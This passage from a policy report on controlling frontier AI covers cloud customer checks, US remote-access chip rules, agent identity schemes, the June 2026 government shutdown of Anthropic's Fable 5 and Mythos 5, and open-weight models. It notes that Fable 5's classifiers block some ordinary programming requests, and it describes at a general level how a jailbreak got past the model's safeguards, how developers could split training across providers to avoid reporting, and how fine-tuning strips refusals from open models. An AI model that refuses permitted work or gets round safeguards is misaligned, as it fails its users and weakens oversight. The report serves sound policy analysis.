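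A developer that wants to avoid the question can divide the work among several providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers set internal warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. With two providers, each would count about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 52 per cent of the threshold, so both would notice. With three, each would count 35 per cent and no warning would go off.

Using all three providers at once would slow the training badly, since the chips need to exchange data constantly. It would be easier for the developer to rent 40,000 H100s from the first provider for 30 days, copy the partly trained model to the second, and finish with the third. Heim and colleagues would therefore have providers monitor the rate of computing as well as the total. Each provider can see that 40,000 H100s would cross the threshold in three months, even if the customer leaves after one.

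A rate limit is less effective against a developer that uses several front companies and smaller clusters. To detect such a developer, providers would have to compare customer lists, and American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they share without revealing the rest. The providers would still have to recognise that two shell companies belong to the same customer.

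The threshold also goes out of date. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power falls below the threshold and goes unnoticed, without hiding anything. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, and to raise it if society got better at coping with the risks.

### What Washington has adopted

The American government came close to requiring identity checks for cloud customers in January 2024, when the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify every foreign customer. President Trump had ordered officials to draft such a rule in January 2021, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers under false names. President Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreigners who trained large AI models. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer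 & Other Requirements*, the duty extended to companies that resell cloud services, and breaking the rules could be a crime.

This proposal was much broader than Egan and Heim's. It would have required a student in Nairobi renting one small server to identify herself to an American company, just like a laboratory renting 40,000 chips. An exiled journalist might have good reason to refuse. Heim and colleagues report criticism that the rule would invade privacy and deter foreign customers from using American providers without stopping many hackers. They limited their own scheme to frontier AI partly for this reason.

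The Commerce Department's proposed rule on identity checks for cloud customers never took effect. Trump removed the basis for the training reports when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists the whole rule as proposed.

A separate bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department require licences for using controlled chips over a network. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. It then needed Senate approval, and on 30 July Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress.

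The Senate version covers companies that rent out raw computing power. IAPS points out that a customer could avoid it by training the same model on a managed platform, where the cloud company runs more of the software. It wants the Senate to include such platforms. The House version appears to cover ordinary online software too, which would include hosted AI models. If so, the Commerce Department could decide which foreigners may use an American chatbot. But when the government restricted foreign access in June 2026, Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality.

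A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared that same month. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that it would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse but wouldn't require them to.

The Trump administration then acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. A data centre that imports the chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese ones. Those already serving Chinese customers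 have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. At 34 per cent utilisation, that many chips would take about 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule affects far smaller customers than Biden's order did. It counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer among its buildings. However, a customer could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies.

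The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States, because it works through chip exports. The Remote Access Security Act would cover them, so Congress probably still has something to add.

An exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which video a social media user sees next, creates another difficulty because the same chips can train a language model. A cloud company can sometimes tell these jobs apart by their traffic and power use, but Heim and colleagues concluded that it can't verify the details of a job without seeing the customer's code or data. The company will therefore have to rely heavily on what customers say they are doing.

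The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) made it a licence condition that the Chinese buyer screen remote users and keep unauthorised ones out. American officials would need a lot of cooperation to check whether a data centre in China was complying.

Egan and Heim wanted identity checks to reveal dangerous AI development by anyone, including Americans. The November rule is based on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. That may be useful for export control, but an American company training a dangerous model in an American data centre wouldn't trigger the rule.

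Any broader scheme could start with a few companies. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Because all three are American, Washington could conveniently cover 62 per cent of the market by requiring them to check customers' identities. Customers who dislike the requirement could switch to providers in the remaining 38 per cent, unless other governments adopt similar checks.

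### Whose agent is this?

Checking the cloud customer doesn't help a shop that receives an order from an AI agent, because the customer may be a large vendor whose agents act for millions of people. The shop in the dishwasher example wants to know which company runs the agent and whether the hotel authorised it to buy a pump.

The simplest agent identifier is a label in the web request that names the software, but anyone can copy a label. Web Bot Auth, a newer method, adds a signature. The agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The method uses HTTP Message Signatures, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, published in 2024. A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key sent the request. It doesn't prove that the agent is safe, or that a customer asked for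 any purchase it makes.

To show whom it is acting for, an AI agent needs a credential that records who delegated authority to it. OAuth already gives most websites a basis for this. It is the standard that lets a person connect a calendar to another app without giving that app the password. The person approves certain permissions, and the app gets a token that grants only those. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending this system with separate tokens for the user, the agent and the authority the user has given the agent.

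Delegation gets harder to check when agents pass work to other agents. The manager's assistant might pass the pump order to a purchasing agent, which might ask a third agent to compare prices. An IETF standard from 2020 lets a token list every party in such a chain. Under the standard, however, the recipient should base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main contents, since the earlier actors are listed only for information. An investigator could trace the order back to the hotel, but the shop wouldn't necessarily check that each agent had followed its instructions.

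The method of cancelling a credential also affects privacy. If the shop checks with the issuer each time that a token is still valid, the manager can cancel it immediately, but the issuer learns where the hotel shops. Having the token expire after an hour instead reveals less to the issuer, but a stolen token works until the hour is up.

A company can apply stricter rules internally with a tool gateway, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, logs each request and decides whether to allow it. Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools that Anthropic released in 2024 and later gave to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. The gateway's rules sit outside the model, so they still apply when an agent has misunderstood its instructions or been tricked. But the gateway controls only the requests that pass through it, so an agent that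 also has an unrestricted web browser can bypass it.

### Buying the pump

The purchase below combines parts of several existing schemes.

1. The manager adds the hotel's card to the agent. The bank checks that it is dealing with the manager, and the card network creates a token, in this case a substitute card number that works only for this agent. The bank can refuse. The manager can later cancel the token and keep the card.
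2. The manager tells the agent to buy a pump for no more than £150 and signs the instruction with a key stored on a phone. The instruction has an expiry date, after which the agent can no longer rely on it.
3. The agent asks a search tool for suitable pumps. The hotel's gateway records the request and can block it.
4. The agent opens a shop's website and signs its request. The shop finds the agent's public key in a directory and checks that the signature is recent and meant for this site. It can turn the agent away. If the directory's operator removes the key, every shop that relies on the directory stops recognising the agent.
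5. The shop offers a pump for £138 and signs the basket, so nobody can alter the price unnoticed. If the manager has asked to approve the final order, this is the last chance to say no.
6. The agent pays with its token. The card network checks the token's limits, and the bank approves or declines the charge.
7. The shop ships the pump. Nobody can revoke the purchase now, but the manager can return the pump or dispute the charge, with the signed instruction as evidence.

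Nearly all these checks test whether an action is authorised. They would stop a thief, or an agent that tried to spend £500, but none would detect that a fake review had led the agent to buy the wrong pump for £138.

Companies had put most of the pieces into use by the start of 2026:

| Scheme | Who runs it | Technical basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Cloudflare and other web companies | HTTP Message Signatures | In use since 2025, with IETF work on a standard |
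| AgentCore Gateway | Amazon | Model Context Protocol and OAuth | On general sale since October 2025 |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Card tokens | Enabled for all US cardholders by the end of 2025 |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | HTTP Message Signatures | Launched in October 2025 |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google and partners | Signed instructions and baskets | Published in September 2025 |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Payment tokens limited by shop and amount | Launched in September 2025 |

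The table shows which schemes are available, but availability is a poor measure of how much people use them. Visa said in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases made by AI agents, while its network processes around 700 million transactions a day. In March 2026, OpenAI cut back its own checkout inside ChatGPT and let shops use their own. Few people depended on these schemes that winter, so the rules were still easy to change.

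Public authorities have played a small part in this. The US standards agency, NIST, started an initiative on agent standards only in early 2026, after the card networks had launched their schemes. Companies designed these checks mainly to prevent fraud and settle disputes, and an overseer who wanted to use them for safety would have to accept them largely as they are.

### The cost of being unidentified

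A criminal won't give an agent an honest identifier. In the Hugging Face intrusion, signatures would have helped only if OpenAI's network had signed all traffic leaving the test, whatever the agent did. Identifiers can still help if websites refuse agents that don't have one or give them less access. But this also restricts people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a patient whose agent is looking up an embarrassing illness.

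A compromise could work like vehicle number plates, which other drivers can see but only certain authorities can trace to an owner. An agent could show a website that some vendor can trace its user, without revealing who the user is. *Visibility into AI Agents* acknowledges that such measures have privacy drawbacks. The compromise doesn't remove them, because the vendor still has the list of names and a government may be able to demand it.

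A small developer who runs an open-weight agent on a home computer can create a signing key in seconds, but the key is useless until it is accepted by a directory that shops trust. If the directory's operator requires a registered company and a security audit, the small developer will probably give up, while a large vendor will barely notice the expense.

These directories could also become hubs more easily than model vendors have, because shops and agents will both prefer the largest one. Two of the companies building agent directories already run the largest international card networks. Cloudflare, which verifies agents for both, carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites. Card networks have cut off lawful customers before, and a directory would give them another way to do so.

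Shops have their own reasons to keep agents out, since an agent that compares prices across the web ignores advertisements and may send the customer to a rival. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary person using Chrome. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user, and that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising. Amazon also offers its own shopping agent. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon accounts while the case continued, but an appeals court put the order on hold within days.

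Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, and an overseer would probably want the same. But once Comet identifies itself, Amazon can block it much more easily, whether for security or competitive reasons.

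## Hosted models and the June 2026 shutdown

The company that hosts the model behind an AI agent can stop the agent everywhere, while Amazon can only keep it out of its own shop. A hosted model's weights stay on servers run by its developer or a cloud partner, so the developer can refuse each new request without having to intercept a shipment or recover a copy. In June 2026 the US government used this control point for the first time, and two of the world's most capable models went offline for everyone within five hours.

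### One set of weights, two products

The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Everyone else got Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards. The two products therefore differ mainly in their safeguards and in who may use them, and Anthropic can change either at short notice.

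When someone sends Fable 5 a request, smaller AI systems called classifiers check whether the request or the answer looks like harmful cybersecurity work. If they flag it, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. As a result, Fable 5 refuses some ordinary programming work. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which lets its staff look for misuse that no single request would reveal.

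A host can also choose its customers, and it can just as easily end access altogether. OpenAI stopped serving software developers in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they were based.

### Letting customers in by stages

Hosting lets a developer give a new model to a few customers first, watch what happens and then widen the group. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, by publishing the weights in four sizes over nine months, but it couldn't have taken any of them back. With GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and admitted people from a waiting list, so it could remove anyone who misused the model. In February 2026, OpenAI began loosening its restrictions on cybersecurity work for professionals who had verified their identity.

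Anthropic's scheme for Mythos was stricter. In April 2026 it gave 12 American technology and financial companies a preview of the model so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. About 40 more American software companies joined the programme, called Project Glasswing, after Anthropic consulted US security agencies.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Glasswing's next expansion went badly. Anthropic sent US officials a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and the officials approved it. The company later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked, but the additions had damaged officials' trust. If the lists didn't overlap, Glasswing had grown from 12 organisations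 to more than 200 in about two months, and access could leak from any new member. Outsiders had already gained unauthorised access to the restricted model in April using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

### From a voluntary framework to a compulsory licence

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that would have made staged access a routine arrangement between developers and the government. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could let the government examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and officials could choose those partners together. The director of the National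 Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models had strong enough hacking abilities to qualify. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Several commentators later accused the administration of contradicting itself, and politically it probably did. But the statement has a narrower legal effect than it seems to, because it denies only that this section creates a licensing power. Another part of the order preserves whatever powers departments already have under other laws.

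Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that it had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected. On Thursday 11 June Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan's sources at Amazon say that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this during a call about something else. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a POLITICO story, says Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies contacted officials.

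Officials pressed Anthropic on Friday to withdraw the models. The company's side says the first call came at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and set a 90-minute deadline. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own staff, with criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

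Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Its terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The list covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

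On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, and cloud customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it soon afterwards. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the rest of Glasswing's members.

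Published accounts put the length of the shutdown at two to three weeks. The licence requirement lasted 18 days, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) confirms its start and end dates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives 19 days, apparently by counting both the first and last days. Bove's headline, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), rounds down, and Sobhan rounds up to about three weeks. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) dates the return of public access to 30 June, when the controls ended, but the public was without Fable 5 from late on 12 June until 1 July, a little over 18 days. Approved users of Mythos 5 waited at least 14 days.

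Accounts of the 90-minute deadline also differ. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) attributes it to the letter, but the company says officials set it by telephone more than four hours earlier.

### Two accounts of the same finding

The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's version. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the barrier between a consumer product and a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A White House official told POLITICO that the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings, and another called the export controls a last resort after hours of begging. Officials were baffled that a man who had compared the dangers of his own technology to a nuclear bomb wouldn't pause it over a known fault. Some outsiders also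 had little sympathy for the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had seen evidence of one narrow bypass, which revealed a few minor, known software flaws. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic thought that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over a finding like this would halt new releases across the industry. A person close to the company denied that officials had begged for anything, and said they had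 simply announced a deadline without explaining the threat.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order kept very little from a foreign spy agency. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has published no evidence against them. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

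The tests don't fully resolve the government's complaint, though. Officials were worried about a safeguard as well as a handful of flaws, and somebody who gets past a safeguard once may get further next time. Their case is also a little stronger because Anthropic trained a new classifier during the shutdown that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It was therefore reasonable to ask for a fix, but less reasonable to expect one in 90 minutes.

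Officials may have had other reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a Chinese organisation had already used Mythos, but it cited a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the suspicion in the talks about the bypass. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Relations between the government and Anthropic were also strained, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk that spring. A judge later found the Pentagon's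 measures illegal, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The quarrel stems from a disagreement about what should trigger a control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes an incremental-risk test, based on whether a model gives an adversary anything new, from a capability-based test, based only on whether the model has the dangerous ability. If Anthropic's comparisons are sound, it easily passes the incremental-risk test, but those comparisons hardly matter under the capability-based one. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the capability-based test, because a government that waits for proof of something new may act after the ability has spread. The capability-based test is also much easier to apply, since officials needn't know what every other model can do.

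Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It would rate how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily people could discover it. A shared scale would have been very useful on 12 June. But the first criterion applies the incremental-risk test, and by Anthropic's account the June finding would have scored close to zero on it. Governments might want a say in the scale before they adopt it, because they would use it on some of the companies drafting it.

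### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on exports of civilian technology with military uses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

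The department did this with an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in every country.

It reached people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If a Canadian engineer in Seattle reads controlled chip designs, American law treats the reading as an export to Canada, even though the designs never cross a border. The rule normally exempts permanent residents, but it still covered many of Anthropic's researchers, including some whom the company might need to repair the safeguards.

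Whether export-control law applies to a hosted model depends on what is treated as the export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities. Of these, the weights fit the law best because they are a file that someone could copy and send abroad. But users never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect few people other than Anthropic's foreign staff.

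The model's answers are a harder case. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, so working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, but ordinary answers such as recipes don't. To ban every answer because a few would be dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate the two, which the two sides disagreed about.

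The remaining possibility is that access itself counts as an export, but the department itself had advised companies since 2009 that remote use does not. Rozenshtein adds that this is why the House of Representatives felt it necessary to pass the Remote Access Security Act in January. This argument is good but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already claims.

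The case for the government rests partly on the purpose of export controls. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that these controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control. A foreign agency that wants to break into a power grid gets much the same help from renting a model as from owning it. Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

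On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions. They asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the consultation process that the emerging-technology provision requires, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could return. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked for answers by 26 June, the day access to Mythos 5 began to return.

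Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have affected them even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to strike down the order and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond both the export control act and the president's emergency economic powers.

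Legion sued 11 days after the order, and the government lifted the order a week later. By the end of July the company had dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's own law firm. No court decided whether using a hosted model from abroad is an export. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but didn't join the suit. It was negotiating with the same officials and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had more to gain from a quick settlement than from a precedent. When the Commerce Department wrote its general rule on remote computing in November, it applied the licence requirement to the chips and avoided the export question.

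### Why a narrow order stopped everyone

On paper, Lutnick's order left every American free to use both models. But sorting users by nationality would have been harder than it sounds.

Suppose the hotel's agent reaches Fable 5 through a booking company's software, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic may know the booking company's account, but it doesn't know which hotel employee is typing or what passport they hold. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists where a customer would have to look for foreign users, including internal tools, coding software and autonomous agents that send requests without anyone logging in. The hotel would have to check its own staff, and each company in the chain would have to pass the result along and vouch for it. The delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose could carry that result,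 but only once businesses adopt them.

An internet address doesn't help much in establishing citizenship, since it only shows roughly where a computer is. Even if Anthropic had checked 200 million people and misjudged only one in a thousand, it would have made 200,000 mistakes. Any foreigner it let through might have exposed it to penalties, so a cautious company would probably turn away many Americans as well.

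Nationality was also a poor guide to danger. An American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 under a perfectly enforced order, while a hospital in Manchester lost it. Other ways of narrowing the order needed much less information about each person:

| Whom or what the order stops | What the provider needs | What Anthropic had on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign nationals | Proof of nationality or residence status for every person behind every account | No reliable check |
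| Users in named countries | The location of the connection and the ownership of the company | A block on access from China |
| Everyone except approved organisations | A short list of customers, each able to control its own users | A list for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5 |
| Dangerous requests from anyone | A filter for the reported technique and someone to test it | Classifiers that the technique had got past |

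The partial exemption of 26 June took the third approach. Oddly, Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, because Anthropic knew who was using it and knew very little about most Fable 5 users. Since access to Mythos 5 had been staged, officials could narrow the group allowed to use it.

Fable 5 returned after Anthropic had filtered the reported technique for all users, regardless of nationality. Anthropic might have been able to introduce a temporary version of this fix on the first evening by widening its classifiers to divert anything resembling cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8, while leaving the rest of the service running. That would have annoyed many programmers, and it might still have missed the technique, which had already gotten past one set of classifiers. Anthropic would have needed a restricted mode built and tested before the emergency to offer this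 option with any confidence, and the government would have needed engineers who could check within hours that it worked.

Rasser wants the response to match the finding. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring, while a moderate increase in risk would call for fewer users and more logging. Temporary restrictions would follow only where a model has a high-risk ability and users can get past its safeguards, and acute threats would call for emergency orders. For each response, the provider would need to have the relevant control ready, and the law would need to let officials order its use. Export licences are poorly suited to this because they mainly govern who receives an item and where.

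### The cost of stopping a service in use

The June 2026 shutdown was close to the easiest case a government could hope for. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few people could have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. Legion's claim of existential harm from losing such a new product deserves some scepticism for the same reasons.

The shutdown still caused harm. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software had to stop, even though the order was meant to protect people from cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to both models while it was evaluating them. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that businesses and governments in allied countries were cut off without warning or contractual remedy, and some European politicians took this as a reason to rely less on American AI.

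Business customers found that their contracts didn't provide for a shutdown like this. Spencer Fane observes that 18 days was longer than the brief outages for which suppliers usually give credits, but shorter than the absences that might let a customer cancel. It advises customers to settle in advance who bears the loss when a government withdraws a model, and to make vendors show that they can switch to another one. Some companies' software moved automatically to the newest model, so they could have been using Fable 5 without having chosen it, and might have learned this only when it failed.

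Some of the disruption continued after access returned. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and some users complained within days that Fable 5 had got worse. Customers also can't tell how likely another shutdown is. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

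Other developers had noticed too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI was acting on a request, under a framework that was still officially voluntary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly that this wasn't quite the best process, but the company complied.

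## Open-weight models and other ways to do without the holder

OpenAI and Anthropic could obey Washington because their models ran on servers they controlled. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, gave up that kind of control over its Kimi K3 model when it published the weights in the summer of 2026. Moonshot can still close its own service and take down the download page, but it can't shut down the copies on other people's machines, even if a government orders it to.

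### What is left to control

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much, because a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards in minutes, according to AISI research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

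Officials would have to act elsewhere. They could target the sites that distribute models, chiefly Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million models by 2025. But removing a model's page only stops new downloads from that page, and people who already have the model can still share it. Even Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter and fits on a portable drive.

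Cloud accounts are more promising, because hardly anyone owns a computer that can run a model this large. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, which represents American start-ups, told US officials that most people would therefore reach such models through cloud companies. But the American rule on remote access to chips starts at roughly 760 H100s and applies only to customers with parent companies in certain countries. If H100s are sufficient, renting 64 of them at $2 an hour each costs about $3,000 a day. A threshold low enough to cover a customer renting 64 chips would also cover many ordinary businesses.

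Refusing to sell chips works more slowly, and it does nothing about smaller open models that run on an ordinary server or a good laptop.

The developer has the best opportunity to limit an open model, just before publishing it. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai, another Chinese company, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. This doesn't seem to have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test.

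Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. This should be harder to undo than a refusal, because an attacker has to teach the model a skill instead of unlocking one it already has.

### How far behind open models are

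All this matters much more because open models are months, not years, behind the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap has varied between about two and six months since 2024, with no obvious trend.

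Estimates for hacking ability come out differently:

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American model | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up at hacking until the middle of 2026. They may have fallen further behind since then. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the open model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's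 hacking index, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models. Some of those scores are based on only a few tests.

All these estimates leave out companies' unreleased models, so a developer's real lead is probably longer than the table shows.

Amazon Ergo is the most awkward model in the table for the US government. Its general score matches that of Claude Fable 5, which the government forced offline in June after a warning from Amazon. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. A general score is a poor measure of hacking ability, so Ergo may well be less dangerous than Fable 5. But even if the government had banned Fable 5 permanently, people abroad would have had access to a model with the same general ability less than six months later.

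### The test of Kimi K3

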